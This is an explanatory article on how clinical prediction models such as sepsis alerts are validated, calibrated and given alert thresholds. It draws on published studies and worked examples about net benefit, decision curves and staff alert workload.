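Prediction models usually perform worse on new patients than on the patients used to develop them. *Artificial intelligence models for predicting acute kidney injury* (2025), a review of models for intensive care, reports that only a third of studies included an external validation, and that the AUROC often fell by 0.05 to 0.1 in the new patients. Part of such a fall can occur because the new patients are more alike, which makes them harder to rank by risk. Distinguishing frail 80-year-olds from healthy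 30-year-olds, for example, is easier than distinguishing among patients on a geriatric ward. In a test of 104 cardiovascular models on data from clinical trials, which tend to enrol similar patients, the median AUROC was 0.64, compared with 0.76 in the development data. Adjusting for the narrower mix of patients raised it to 0.68, recovering about a third of the difference.

Some models perform well at sites other than the one where they were developed. Valan, Prakash and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating sepsis watch generalizability through multisite external validation*, tested Sepsis Watch, a model from Duke Health in North Carolina, on 205,005 encounters in the emergency departments of a community health system. The AUROC ranged from 0.906 to 0.960 across four sites. Many emergency visits are easy to rank as low risk, so these figures are a poor guide to how the model would perform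 on inpatient wards.

### Two models with the same AUROC

As explained in the first section, the AUROC does not measure whether the predicted risks are accurate. To see the harm that inaccurate risks can do, suppose that two models sort the 10,000 admissions from that section into the same three groups. Model A gives each group its true risk, and model B gives each group twice its true risk.

| Patients | Developed sepsis | Observed risk | Model A | Model B |
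|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8,000 | 160 | 2% | 2% | 4% |
| 1,500 | 150 | 10% | 10% | 20% |
| 500 | 100 | 20% | 20% | 40% |

Both models have an AUROC of 0.72. Suppose the hospital sends a nurse to every patient with a predicted risk of 15% or more. The nurse visits 500 patients under model A, of whom 100 develop sepsis, and 2,000 patients under model B, of whom 250 develop sepsis. The extra 1,500 visits all go to patients whose true risk is below 15%.

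Calibration-in-the-large exposes the error. Model A predicts 410 cases and the hospital sees 410, so the ratio of observed to expected cases (O/E) is 1. Model B predicts 820, so its O/E ratio is 0.5. Statisticians also fit a line to the log-odds, where the odds are the risk divided by 1 minus the risk:

log-odds(observed risk) = a + b × log-odds(predicted risk)

The calibration slope is b, and its ideal value is 1. With b fixed at 1, a is another measure of calibration-in-the-large, and its ideal value is 0. For model B, a is about −0.8, so the predictions are too high overall. Its slope is still close to ideal, at about 0.92, because doubling the risks moves all three groups by similar amounts on the log-odds scale. Someone who checked only the AUROC and the slope could miss that every risk is twice what it should be.

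A model can also get the average risk right but overestimate high risks. Riley and colleagues took a model that predicts death within 30 days of a heart attack, built on 2,188 patients, and tested it on 38,642 others. The AUROC was 0.81 and the O/E ratio was 1.01, so the average predicted risk was almost exactly right. But the calibration slope was 0.72, because the model overestimated risks above about 20%.

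A calibration plot can show where the errors lie, but many papers divide patients into ten equal groups and plot only ten points. In the heart attack example, nine of the ten points fell below a predicted risk of 20%, where calibration was good. The tenth, at about 40%, averaged everyone above that level and hid the worst errors. Riley and colleagues therefore want a smooth curve based on individual patients, with a confidence interval. They reject the Hosmer-Lemeshow test, a common check that also relies on groups, because its p-value depends on sample size and does not show the size or direction of the error.

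A calibration error matters more when it could change a treatment decision. If doctors would treat anyone with a risk above 10%, it makes little difference whether a patient's true risk is 40% or 60%. The heart attack model was well calibrated between 5% and 10%, where a decision might change, so it could still be useful.

### Sample size, gaps in the data and subgroups

Estimating calibration takes more patients than estimating the AUROC. Riley, Snell and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluation of clinical prediction models (part 3)*, simulated 100 small validation studies of a perfectly calibrated covid-19 model, each with 100 patients and about 43 events. For patients with predicted risks below 5%, the calibration curves gave observed risks from 0 to about 30%. A researcher who ran only one of these studies could easily have judged a good model unsafe.

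A traditional rule of thumb calls for at least 100 patients with the outcome and 100 without, or 200 of each for a calibration curve. Riley and colleagues prefer to calculate the sample size from the precision they want. For a new test of ISARIC 4C in a population where 43% of patients deteriorate, they calculated that reasonably precise estimates would require 347 patients for the AUROC, 423 for the O/E ratio and 949 for the calibration slope. The study should therefore enrol at least 949 patients, of whom about 408 would deteriorate. If 5% are likely to have missing data, it should enrol 999.

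These numbers apply to one model in one population, and a more uniform group of patients would need a larger study. As a rough guide for sepsis, a hospital where 4.1% of patients develop it would need about 10,000 admissions to see 408 cases. If a dataset already exists, researchers can reverse the calculation to find out how precise the results will be before paying for access.

A confidence interval accounts only for chance variation in sampling patients like those in the study, so it gives little information about how the model will perform at another hospital. It can also be too narrow if researchers treat repeated scores from the same patient as independent. A patient who stays for a week may have more than 600 closely related scores from a model that updates every 15 minutes. Researchers who bootstrap the interval should therefore resample whole patients rather than single scores.

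Missing values are a practical problem as well as a statistical one. On a ward, a missing lactate result often means that nobody thought the patient ill enough to test. If researchers drop every patient without a lactate result, they test the model mainly on patients whom staff were already worried about. If they fill the gap using results from later in the stay, they use information that would not be available when the model is used in practice. Riley and colleagues recommend following whatever rule the developers set for missing values in real use. Most developers set none, so researchers may have to compare several plausible methods, and it is still unclear which approach is best.

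A model with good overall figures can also work badly for some groups of patients. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* (Tuttle, Maas and colleagues, 2026, preprint) tested version 2 of the Epic model on 31,951 hospitalisations at three Boston-area hospitals, using an alert threshold of 25 for every patient.

| Age | Hospitalisations with sepsis | AUROC | Sensitivity | Specificity |
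|---|---|---|---|---|
| Under 34 | 54 of 7,647 | 0.87 | 35% | 99% |
| 34 to 69 | 445 of 16,485 | 0.86 | 59% | 91% |
| Over 69 | 550 of 7,808 | 0.75 | 67% | 68% |
| All | 1,049 of 31,951 | 0.86 | 62% | 88% |

More than half the sepsis cases were in patients over 69, for whom the AUROC was 0.75, compared with 0.86 overall. Part of the overall figure comes from ranking older patients above younger ones, which doesn't require a model. Nearly a third of the older patients without sepsis would have set off an alert. The model missed about two-thirds of the cases in patients under 34, but there were only 54 such cases, so the true sensitivity in that group could be anywhere from about a quarter to a half. The AUROC was similar for men and women, and ranged from 0.84 to 0.90 across racial groups.

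### Why no model is ever simply "validated"

Van Calster, Steyerberg and colleagues (2023) argue in *There is no such thing as a validated prediction model* that nobody should call a model "validated", although developers often do so after a good external validation. They give three reasons to expect a model's performance to vary, however well the first tests go.

Patients differ between places, even when studies have the same entry criteria. Researchers tested a model that predicts death from covid-19 in 24 groups of patients from 16 countries. Its average AUROC was 0.77. Its average O/E ratio was 0.65, which means that it predicted too many deaths on average. The researchers used the variation between groups to calculate a 95% prediction interval for the O/E ratio, which is the range to expect in a new place. The interval ran from 0.23 to 1.89, so a new hospital might have anywhere from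 about a quarter to nearly twice as many deaths as the model predicted.

Measurements differ too. The first section described an imaging model that might recognise the scanner rather than the disease, and something similar has happened with a model that looked for hip fractures on X-rays. Its AUROC was 0.78, but this fell to 0.67 when researchers compared patients with and without a fracture who were alike in age, sex, weight, pain and recent falls. When they also matched the patients on factors such as scanner type and the urgency of the request, it was 0.52, barely better than chance. A model trained on rough measurements may also give worse predictions when staff take careful ones.

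Finally, a model's calibration can worsen as medicine changes. EuroSCORE predicts death in hospital after heart surgery, and researchers compared its predictions with the results of 317,292 operations in Britain and Ireland between 2001 and 2011. At the start, it predicted that 5.6% of patients would die, and 4.1% did. By the end, it predicted 7.6%, and only 2.8% died. The O/E ratio fell from 0.73 to 0.37, but the AUROC stayed between 0.79 and 0.85 with no steady decline, so a hospital that tracked only the AUROC would have missed the change. Using a model can also affect its calibration. If staff act on its predictions and prevent some of the deaths, the predicted risks will look too high.

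Van Calster and colleagues argue that a model could do well in dozens of varied places, on recent data, and still not deserve the label "validated". Such a record would be important and reassuring, they say, but it could not guarantee good results in the next hospital or the next year.

This argument is more useful as a warning about how people use the word "validated" than as a literal rule. Laboratories and patients vary for blood tests too, so a literal rule would exclude almost every medical test. People often call a model validated because of a single favourable study or an AUROC above some round number such as 0.7, but neither standard has a statistical basis. A hospital can still base a decision on a narrower statement, such as "at these three hospitals, in 2025, the AUROC was 0.85 and the predicted risks were about right up to 30%". It can then compare its own patients, equipment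 and practices with those at the three hospitals, and test the model locally before using it.

### One sepsis model in two versions

The Epic sepsis model shows how much measured performance can depend on the model's version and where it is tested. A 2021 study at the University of Michigan tested version 1 on 38,455 hospitalisations, of which 2,552 (7%) involved sepsis. The AUROC was 0.63. Epic's internal documentation had reported 0.76 to 0.83, according to Fierce Healthcare's *Epic's widely used sepsis prediction model falls short among Michigan Medicine patients*. At the hospital's threshold, the model flagged 18% of patients but missed 67% of sepsis cases. About 12% of the flagged patients had sepsis. Only 183 flagged patients, or one in 38, had sepsis and had not received timely antibiotics.

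Other hospitals had similar trouble with version 1. *A Systematic Review and Meta-analysis of Externally Validated Epic Clinical Decision Support* (2026) combined three studies covering 922,754 patients and found an average AUROC of 0.65 (confidence interval 0.61 to 0.70). Heterogeneity was 99.7%, so chance explains almost none of the differences between the results. This figure does not show how large the differences were, because even small differences bring it near 100% in studies this large. The full review covered 22 studies of several Epic tools, and none of the tools had an average AUROC above 0.79, according to TechTarget's *Epic clinical decision support tools show modest performance*. For three of the tools, including the sepsis model, the average was below the whole range that Epic had reported.

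An Epic spokesperson told TechTarget that most of these studies tested first-generation models. The spokesperson added that the current sepsis model can be adapted to each site, and that an independent study had validated it across four health systems.

Readers should not judge version 2 by version 1's AUROC of 0.65, but that result still matters. In August 2025, Epic said that more than 100 organisations still used version 1, while 95 organisations, with 731 hospitals, used version 2.

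The study the spokesperson cited, *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, covers 227,091 encounters. Each of the four health systems had already tuned version 2 to its own past patients. To compare them, the researchers set the threshold at each site to give a sensitivity of 60%.

| | Michigan | Oregon | Emory | MetroHealth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Encounters with sepsis | 4.1% | 6.4% | 3.5% | 1.8% |
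| Share of sepsis cases starting in the emergency department | 39% | 44% | 72% | 60% |
| AUROC | 0.82 | 0.85 | 0.90 | 0.92 |
| Threshold score for 60% sensitivity | 14 | 29 | 37 | 35 |
| Specificity | 83% | 88% | 94% | 96% |
| PPV | 13% | 26% | 25% | 20% |

Version 2 performed better than version 1 at every site. On the same patients, version 1 had AUROCs of 0.65 to 0.84 and PPVs of 7% to 14%. But the sites still differed after local tuning. Emory's threshold of 37 would have detected well under 60% of cases at Michigan, and Michigan's threshold of 14 would have produced many more false alerts at Emory. Readers could not have predicted such differences from one site's confidence interval, since the interval for AUROC was 0.81 to 0.83 at Michigan and 0.92 to 0.93 at MetroHealth.

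The researchers suggest that the model is better at detecting sepsis already present when patients arrive than sepsis that develops in hospital. Michigan and Oregon each contributed one large referral hospital, where patients have more complicated conditions and sepsis tends to appear later. MetroHealth had the highest AUROC, but its PPV was lower than Oregon's because sepsis was much rarer at MetroHealth.

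The researchers calculated the 60% sensitivity without patients who met the sepsis criteria in the first hour, because Epic advises against relying on scores from that hour if there is no blood count yet. These patients made up 30% of the sepsis cases at Michigan, 15% at Oregon, 10% at Emory and 20% at MetroHealth. Counting them all as missed would lower the sensitivity to 42%, 51%, 54% and 48%, respectively. That is harsh, because patients who have sepsis on arrival may be obviously ill and leave little time for a warning, but it gives a better idea of how much of a hospital's sepsis the alert could help with.

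Label leakage seems to be a smaller problem than in version 1. When the researchers moved the cut-off back to the first order for antibiotics, lactate or cultures, the AUROC fell by only 0.01 to 0.03. Among the cases the model detected, the median warning time before that order ranged from 1.4 hours at Emory to 7.1 hours at Michigan.

The comparison may still be biased in favour of version 2, because its alerts were live during the study while version 1 ran in the background. A live alert could have prompted a doctor to order cultures and antibiotics, and those orders are part of the Sepsis-3 label. Some patients may therefore have been labelled as having sepsis partly because of the alert. The researchers point out that the recorded rate of sepsis did not change after the switch, and that all four systems had previously used version 1's alerts in the same workflow. Both facts make a large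 bias less likely. The study did not test whether version 2 reduced deaths.

### Counting patients or counting predictions

A model that updates every 15 minutes produces a long series of scores for each patient, so researchers have to decide what to count. Tuttle and colleagues analysed the same scores in more than one way. The scores came from the general version of the Epic model, which the hospitals ran silently and without local tuning.

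In the patient-level analysis, each hospitalisation counted once. The researchers used the highest score in the eight hours before onset for patients with sepsis, and the highest score of the whole stay for everyone else. The AUROC was 0.86 and the PPV was 14.5%, or about six false alerts for each correct one.

The prediction-level analysis assessed each patient every hour, starting two hours after admission. Each assessment compared the highest score from the previous two hours with whether sepsis began in the next eight. The analysis then averaged the results over all the hours of the stay. The AUROC was 0.62 and the PPV was about 4%, or 24 false alerts for each correct one.

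Part of the gap comes from how each analysis counts early alerts. Take a patient who sets off an alert at 08:00 on Monday and develops sepsis at 20:00 on Tuesday. The patient-level analysis covers only the eight hours before onset, so it leaves out the Monday alert. The prediction-level analysis counts that alert as a false positive. Patients without sepsis also had a median stay of only 4.7 hours, which gave them little time to produce a high score. Tuttle and colleagues argue that the patient-level AUROC does not match any real decision, because it takes sensitivity from an eight-hour window and specificity from an entire stay. A clinician can't choose the right window without knowing when sepsis will begin.

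The hour-by-hour comparison probably also lowers the AUROC because it compares patients only with others at the same point in their stay. This removes the easy comparisons between newly arrived patients, who have both higher scores and more sepsis, and patients later in their stay. In the first two hours, 13.6% of predictions reached the alert threshold, compared with 1.7% to 2.9% later, and 72% of the sepsis cases began within 12 hours of admission.

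The figure of 0.62 should therefore not be treated as the model's "true" accuracy. The four-system study, which used locally tuned versions and reported one result for all predictions at each site, found a prediction-level AUROC of 0.75 to 0.85 for sepsis within 12 hours. This was lower than the patient-level range of 0.82 to 0.92, but the gap was much smaller than in Boston. There were still many false alerts. Staff would have had to deal with 21 to 35 alerts for each one followed by sepsis within 12 hours, or 4 to 8 if sepsis at any later point in the stay counted.

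Hospitals often mute repeat alerts so that staff don't receive one every 15 minutes. When Tuttle and colleagues simulated muting for eight hours after each alert, the AUROC fell to 0.53, close to chance. They attribute this to early false alerts blocking later ones that would have been correct. Suppose a patient triggers an alert at 13:00 and develops sepsis at 22:00. The 13:00 alert counts as false because sepsis was nine hours away, and muting then blocks any alert until 21:00. By this measure the model has almost entirely failed, but a nurse may have examined the patient at 13:00 and watched them more closely all afternoon. The result is a good reason to test a muting rule before adopting it, but it does not show that the first alert was useless.

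Each method suits a different decision. A hospital needs patient-level sensitivity and PPV if it wants to put high-risk patients on a watch list or estimate how many patients a nurse would have to see at least once. Prediction-level results are better for a nurse who has just received an alert and wants to know how likely sepsis is in the next few hours. To plan staffing, a hospital needs a count of the alerts that remain after muting. Vendors' claims are hard to compare unless each vendor states its method, time window and muting rule.

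### How often researchers report these checks

Few published models come with this much evidence. *Before Sepsis Strikes* (Alghoul, Alabid and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 45 studies of models that predict sepsis and related complications after major abdominal surgery. Eleven of the studies dealt with sepsis, and the rest dealt mostly with wound infections, leaks from a surgical join in the bowel, and similar problems.

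| Reported in the study | Studies out of 45 |
|---|---|
| Test at another site, in a later period or by independent researchers | 15 |
| Explicit analysis of calibration | 9 |
| Net benefit or a similar estimate of usefulness | 7 |
| Effect on care or patients when staff used the model | 0 |

The 15 independent tests had mixed results. The AUROC of a sepsis model for abdominal surgery fell from 0.89 to 0.78 in new patients, although the researchers had also changed the definition of sepsis between the two datasets. The AUROC of a model for infection after gastrointestinal surgery hardly changed, from 0.738 to 0.730, and its calibration slope was 1.008 among 8,464 new patients. Many models in the review had higher AUROCs, but surgeons have more reason to trust this model's risk estimates.

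*Prediction models for mortality in patients with sepsis* (2026), a review of 84 studies, also found little rigorous external validation and a high risk of bias.

Failing to check calibration can hide a serious fault. In the review by Alghoul and colleagues, one model for predicting infection after surgery had an AUROC of 0.934, among the highest for that outcome. Its developers did check calibration and found that the model overestimated patients' risks.

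## Choosing the alert threshold with clinicians and patients

A hospital with a well-tested sepsis model still has to decide how high a patient's risk must be before a nurse checks on them. A lower threshold finds more sepsis but causes more needless visits. Validation data show how many errors of each kind to expect at any threshold, but not how many needless visits one earlier diagnosis is worth. *Three myths about risk thresholds for prediction models* (Wynants, van Smeden and colleagues, 2019) lists as a myth the belief that a statistician can calculate the best threshold from the data alone.

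### From a balance of harms to a threshold

Consider a patient whose risk of sepsis is p. If the patient has sepsis, a nurse's visit brings a benefit B, the gain from finding it sooner. If not, the visit does harm H: lost nursing time, a broken night's sleep, blood tests and perhaps unnecessary antibiotics. On average a visit gains p × B and costs (1 − p) × H. The two are equal when

p / (1 − p) = H / B

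The risk that satisfies this equation is the threshold probability. Above it, acting is better than not acting. Suppose doctors and nurses agree that finding one case earlier is worth up to 19 needless visits. Then H/B is 1/19 and p is 5%. If they would accept only nine, p is 10%.

Pauker and Kassirer set out this reasoning in *The threshold approach to clinical decision making* (1980), with one threshold for ordering a test and another for treating without testing. A patient's risk can be above the threshold for a nurse's visit but well below the threshold for antibiotics.

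Wynants and colleagues use ADNEX, a model that estimates the risk that an ovarian tumour is malignant, as an example. They measure harm as the percentage of women who die or become severely ill. They roughly estimate this at 95% when doctors miss a cancer, 15% when they find one, and 5% when they operate unnecessarily. Finding a cancer therefore lowers this risk by 80 percentage points and an unnecessary operation raises it by 5, so the threshold is 5 / (5 + 80), or about 6%.

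In the same data, a threshold of 31% gave the fewest wrong classifications. That would be the right choice only if missing a cancer were no worse than operating needlessly. Among 1,000 such women, 410 of them with cancer, raising the threshold from 6% to 31% would spare about 142 women an unnecessary operation and miss about 41 more cancers. By the estimates above, surgery would severely harm about 7 fewer women, and missed cancers would severely harm about 33 more.

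The benefit of acting also depends on how well the treatment works. Suppose a drug causes a serious side effect in 1% of patients and cuts the risk of a heart attack by a tenth. If the two events are equally bad, the drug is worth giving only to patients whose heart attack risk is above 10%. If it cuts the risk by a fifth, the threshold falls to 5%, as Vickers, van Calster and Steyerberg (2019) explain in *A simple, step-by-step guide to interpreting decision curve analysis*. When a team has already started treating a patient for sepsis, acting on an alert adds almost no benefit, so the threshold is higher.

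The harm of a false alert depends on what staff do next. *Development and external validation of an interpretable machine learning model* (2026) describes a model that predicts death in neurocritical care. At the chosen threshold, nearly 70% of the patients it flagged survived to discharge. A false flag does little harm if staff respond by monitoring the patient more closely, but the patient could die if a doctor limits treatment because of it. The paper rules out using the threshold to limit treatment.

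### Net benefit on the 10,000 admissions

The threshold probability makes it possible to put true and false alerts on one scale. With TP for true positives, FP for false positives and n for all the patients assessed:

net benefit = TP/n − (FP/n) × p/(1 − p)

Vickers, Van Calster and Steyerberg (2016), in *Net benefit approaches to the evaluation of prediction models*, compare the weight p/(1 − p) to an exchange rate. A wine importer who buys in euros and sells in dollars has to convert one currency into the other to calculate the profit. Net benefit is measured in true positives, so a value of 0.01 is equivalent to finding one case per 100 patients with no false alerts.

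The illustrative alert from the first section flagged 246 of 410 sepsis cases among 10,000 admissions and gave 1,630 false alerts. The table compares it with visiting every patient and visiting none.

| Threshold probability | False alerts that cancel out one true alert | Net benefit of the alert | Act on all | Act on none |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 99 | 0.023 | 0.031 | 0 |
| 5% | 19 | 0.016 | −0.0095 | 0 |
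| 10% | 9 | 0.0065 | −0.066 | 0 |
| 15% | 5.7 | −0.004 | −0.128 | 0 |

At 5%, the 1,630 false alerts cancel out about 86 of the 246 true ones, so the alert is worth as much to the hospital as finding 160 cases with no false alerts. At 10%, each needless visit counts for more, and the benefit falls to the equivalent of 65 cases. At 15%, the false alerts outweigh the true ones, and the hospital would do better to switch the alert off.

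Visiting everyone finds all 410 cases, but at a 5% threshold the 9,590 needless visits cancel out the benefit of finding about 505 cases, which leaves the hospital the equivalent of 95 cases worse off than if it did nothing. Visiting everyone is the best of the three policies only for someone with a very low threshold, such as 1%.

The alert beats both alternatives at threshold probabilities between about 2% and 13%. These limits are the risks of sepsis, given in the first section, for patients without an alert and for patients with one. Someone who would act at a risk of 1% should also visit the patients without an alert, but someone who would act only at a risk of 15% or more has no reason to visit a patient just because the alert went off.

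### Decision curves

The table uses one fixed alert rule and varies only the value judgement, whereas a full decision curve also varies the cut-off. For each threshold probability along the horizontal axis, researchers flag every patient whose predicted risk is at least that high, recount the true and false positives, and plot the net benefit. They add lines showing the net benefit of acting on all patients and on none.

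Because the cut-off is now a predicted risk, a model does better on the curve when its predicted risks are accurate. Models A and B from the previous section had the same AUROC, although model B doubled every risk. At a threshold probability of 15%, model A has a net benefit of 0.003. Model B's net benefit is −0.006 because it leads to extra visits, so a hospital that used it at this threshold would be worse off than with no model.

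Small differences in net benefit can be hard to interpret. In *Performance evaluation of predictive AI models to support medical decisions*, Van Calster, Collins and colleagues (2024) tested ADNEX on 894 women, 434 of whom had a malignant tumour. At a threshold of 10%, its net benefit was 0.44, compared with 0.43 for giving everyone advanced surgery. In their 2019 guide, Vickers and colleagues recommend counting the interventions avoided instead when the usual practice is to act on everyone. By that measure, using ADNEX is equivalent to sparing 13 in every 100 women unnecessary advanced surgery without missing any more cancers.

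Results for sepsis are weaker. *The Impact of Evaluation Strategy on Sepsis Prediction Model Performance Metrics* (2026) reports modest net benefit at low thresholds in one intensive care dataset and limited benefit in another, from Berlin.

People can't use a decision curve to choose the threshold either. They should first settle which thresholds are reasonable, given the harms, and then check whether the model is useful at those thresholds. Vickers and colleagues describe researchers who reverse this order. They notice that a model does best between 30% and 40%, then advise patients to have treatment if their risk is above that level.

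### What the Youden index assumes

Many researchers choose the cut-off with the highest Youden index, which is sensitivity plus specificity minus 1. The index gives a percentage point of sensitivity the same weight as a percentage point of specificity, even though the two can represent very different numbers of patients. Among the 10,000 admissions, one point of sensitivity is about 4 patients with sepsis, while one point of specificity is about 96 patients without it. Using the index therefore means counting one missed case as equal to about 23 false alerts. In the ovarian data, where 41% of the women had cancer, it means counting one missed cancer as equal to about 1.4 needless operations.

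Van Calster and colleagues point out that maximising the Youden index amounts to setting the threshold probability at the prevalence. Both exchange rates therefore follow from how common the disease is, rather than from anyone's choice.

In *Determining a Clinically Applicable Cutoff in AI Algorithms for Predicting Clinical Deterioration*, Jang, Choi and colleagues (2026) studied 48,790 admissions to a Korean hospital that used a model to predict cardiac arrest and unplanned transfer to intensive care. The last column of the table converts their alarm rates to rates for a full 30-bed ward.

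| Method of choosing the cut-off | Sensitivity | Specificity | Alarms per 100 patient-days | Alarms on a 30-bed ward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Highest Youden index | 78% | 84% | 19.2 | 6 a day |
| Highest F1 score | 19% | 99.7% | 0.7 | 1 every 5 days |
| Acceptable workload | 59% | 95% | 6.4 | 2 a day |

The F1 score, popular in machine learning, combines PPV with sensitivity. Here it led to a cut-off so high that the model missed most of the warning signs. The workload method selected a good cut-off from those that produced 3 to 10 alarms per 100 patient-days. This cut-off gave an average warning time of 219 minutes, compared with 255 for the Youden cut-off.

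Several of the researchers work for AITRICS, the company that makes the model. The study calculated sensitivity per prediction rather than per patient. It also took the acceptable range from earlier literature, so it doesn't show that nurses at this hospital would have agreed to that range.

In breast screening, the Youden cut-off can err in a more dangerous direction. *A novel statistical framework for quantifying risks and benefits of AI automation* (2026) simulates a model that rules out some mammograms so that radiologists don't have to read them. The Youden cut-off would save 85,220 readings and leave 223 cancers among the unread images, while a more cautious cut-off would save 41,127 readings and leave 49 cancers. Radiologists might have missed some of these cancers anyway. Compared with the cautious cut-off, the Youden cut-off leaves one more cancer unread for every 253 extra readings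 it saves. Radiologists and the women they screen might reasonably prefer the cautious cut-off.

### Who takes part and what to ask them

*Clinical prediction models using machine learning in oncology* (Collins, Chester-Jones and colleagues, 2025) recommends involving clinicians, patients and the public from the outset, partly to establish whether anyone needs the model. For a sepsis alert threshold, doctors can estimate the harm of a delay and how often a false alert would lead to antibiotics. The nurses who answer alerts know how long a visit takes and which other work would have to wait, and managers know how many staff will be on duty overnight. Patients can say how they weigh extra blood tests and night-time visits against a missed infection.

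Duke Health's Sepsis Watch is one of the better-documented cases. An earlier alert system at Duke had caused significant alarm fatigue without improving outcomes. Sendak, Ratliff and colleagues (2020) report in *Real-World Integration of a Sepsis Deep Learning Technology Into Routine Clinical Care* that clinical leaders prioritized PPV for the new system. The clinical team chose to send the alerts to rapid response nurses, who already looked after deteriorating patients across the hospital. The paper's list of design team members includes data scientists, statisticians, several kinds of doctor, these nurses and IT leaders, but no patients.

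Clinicians in another hospital's emergency department reviewed a sepsis model's overall results and individual cases for two months before choosing a cut-off of 0.05 (*Prospective evaluation of an automated method to identify patients with severe sepsis*, 2016). Reviewing real cases was a sensible way to find out what that score meant in practice, because naïve Bayes models like this one are often badly calibrated and 0.05 did not correspond to a 5% risk.

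How a question is put to staff affects how useful their answers are. In *Stakeholder Perspectives on an Inpatient Hypoglycemia Informatics Alert* (2021), most of the clinicians surveyed wanted an alert for low blood sugar to have a sensitivity and specificity of at least 70%. They also worried that colleagues would learn to ignore an alert that was often wrong at launch. But a sepsis alert that just met the 70% standard in the 10,000 admissions would give 2,877 false alerts and 287 true ones, or ten false alerts for each true one. Some of the clinicians who asked for 70% might have been dismayed by so many false alerts.

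Thresholds are easier to think about as numbers of patients. In an example from Vickers and colleagues' 2016 paper, a urologist explains when to biopsy for suspected prostate cancer. The urologist would do no more than 10 biopsies to find one high-grade cancer, which gives a threshold of 10%. Some colleagues might biopsy at 6% or 7%, but the urologist thinks nobody should go below 5%, because about 4% of biopsies cause an infection and the risk of cancer ought to be higher than that. Some patients who are older or dislike procedures might wait until the risk reaches 15%, but few would refuse a biopsy at 20%. The resulting range of thresholds is 5% to 20%.

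Clinicians and patients should also consider the additional patients that a more sensitive threshold would flag, since the PPV of all alerts together can hide a low PPV in this group. *Validation and performance of a geriatric early warning score (GEWS)* (2025) estimates the effect of adding a more sensitive rule to a warning score on a 24-bed ward for older patients. Over ten days, the rule would produce about 14 extra alarms and detect one extra event. A ward that adopts it accepts 13 unnecessary checks to detect that event, which implies a threshold probability of about 7%, whatever the PPV of its other alarms.

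### What patients would accept

Vickers and colleagues argue that patients need not help set the range of thresholds for a study, because a doctor can allow for differences in their preferences, as the urologist did. This relies on doctors guessing those preferences well. Wynants and colleagues note that doctors' judgements tend to differ from patients' views, and that patients' views ultimately matter more.

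Most studies comparing clinicians' and patients' preferences concern cancer, so they are only a rough guide to sepsis. *Preferences for multi-cancer tests (MCTs) in primary care* (2025) asked general practitioners and members of the public in England to choose between hypothetical blood or stool tests for several cancers. The tests differed in qualities such as negative predictive value, the share of patients with a negative result who are free of cancer. Participants' choices implied that if this value fell from 99.9% to 96.0%, the public would want PPV to rise by 12.5 percentage points in compensation, while general practitioners would want a rise of 32.4 points. Relative to false alarms, the doctors minded false reassurance more than twice as much as the public did.

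In contrast, women interviewed in Sweden for *Women's perceptions and attitudes towards the use of AI in mammography* (2024) wanted the AI set to high sensitivity. They thought it better for more women to go through the worry of a false positive than for one cancer to go undetected. The two studies don't necessarily conflict, because interviews can show what people fear most without showing how many false alarms they would accept to avoid it.

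A hospital could put the question to patients more concretely. In *Public (un)willingness to trade-off benefits and harms in decisions about cancer screening*, Dennison, Wright and colleagues (2026) gave members of the UK public information about screening, then asked them to weigh numbers of diagnoses and prevented deaths against false positives, false negatives and overdiagnoses (cancers that would never have caused harm). They also analysed whether preferences differed between groups. For sepsis, a patient panel might compare two imaginary wards, one where nurses find 200 cases early and disturb 1,000 other patients, and another where they find 250 and disturb 1,800. Anyone who prefers the second ward accepts at least 16 more needless visits for each extra case found early.

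A hospital could combine these methods as follows:

1. Write down the action that an alert will trigger, so that everyone is judging the same thing.
2. Ask doctors, nurses and patients separately how many needless actions they would accept to find one more case, and why. Record the range as well as the average.
3. Ask the staff who will answer the alerts how many they can handle on a day shift and on a night shift.
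4. Have a statistician show, for several cut-offs, the expected alerts per shift, cases found, cases missed and net benefit. Include real cases from just above and just below each cut-off.
5. Choose a cut-off together, and record the reasons and a date for looking at it again.

### How many alerts staff can answer

When staff capacity is limited, the alert threshold may have to be higher than the threshold probability. *From Sentiment to Signal* (2026), a proposal for a new kind of intensive care alert, recommends agreeing on an alert budget with the clinical team before training the model. In its example, a 20-bed unit scores each patient six times a day, which produces 120 scores a day. If 5% of scores trigger an alert, staff get six alerts a day, and with a PPV of 20% about five of them need no action. If staff will tolerate only two alerts a day and want at least one in three to be worth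 acting on, no more than 1.7% of scores may trigger an alert and PPV must be at least 33%. A model that can't meet both conditions is unsuitable for that unit, even if its AUROC is high.

Ordinary net benefit assumes that someone acts on every alert. Singh, Shah and Vickers (2023), in *Assessing the net benefit of machine learning models in the presence of resource constraints*, therefore calculate a "realized net benefit", the net benefit that remains when resources are limited, for example when only three intensive care beds are free. Suppose nurses can answer only 1,000 of the 1,876 alerts in the sepsis example, and answer them in the order they arrive. They would find about 131 cases instead of 246, and at a threshold probability of 5% the net benefit would fall from 0.016 to about 0.0085. Raising the alert threshold until only 1,000 patients set off an alert would be better, because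 the nurses would then visit those at highest risk.

Either way, some patients with a risk above 5% would get no visit. The hospital should record that the reason is a shortage of staff. Otherwise people may later mistake the higher threshold for a medical judgement that those patients didn't need a visit.

Other checks can catch some of the patients that a high threshold misses. *Implementation of an opioid use disorder (OUD) machine-learning phenotype in real-time* (2026) describes a model that helps emergency departments find patients for a treatment trial. Because few staff were available to review patients, the team considered the expected number of alerts per shift at each site and set a threshold that favoured PPV over sensitivity. Separate rules identify patients the model may miss, such as those who received naloxone, an antidote to opioids, before they reached hospital.

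Agreeing on a threshold doesn't guarantee a manageable workload. *Deployment of machine learning algorithms to predict sepsis* (2023), a systematic review, describes one group that set its threshold separately at each site through repeated rounds of improvement. Clinicians still often found the number of patients they had to review unmanageable.

### When people disagree or patient groups fare differently

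Some disagreements about the threshold disappear once everyone has the same action in mind. A doctor thinking of antibiotics will want a higher threshold than a nurse thinking of a five-minute visit. Other disagreements don't affect whether to use the model. Clinicians from several countries gave Van Calster and colleagues thresholds for advanced ovarian surgery ranging from 5% to 40%. ADNEX had a higher net benefit across that whole range than operating on everyone or on no one, so the clinicians could all support its use.

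Vickers and colleagues give a less favorable example, a hypothetical blood marker for prostate cancer. Below a threshold of about 11%, biopsying every man was better than relying on the marker. The marker would therefore help only doctors and patients who were fairly reluctant about biopsy.

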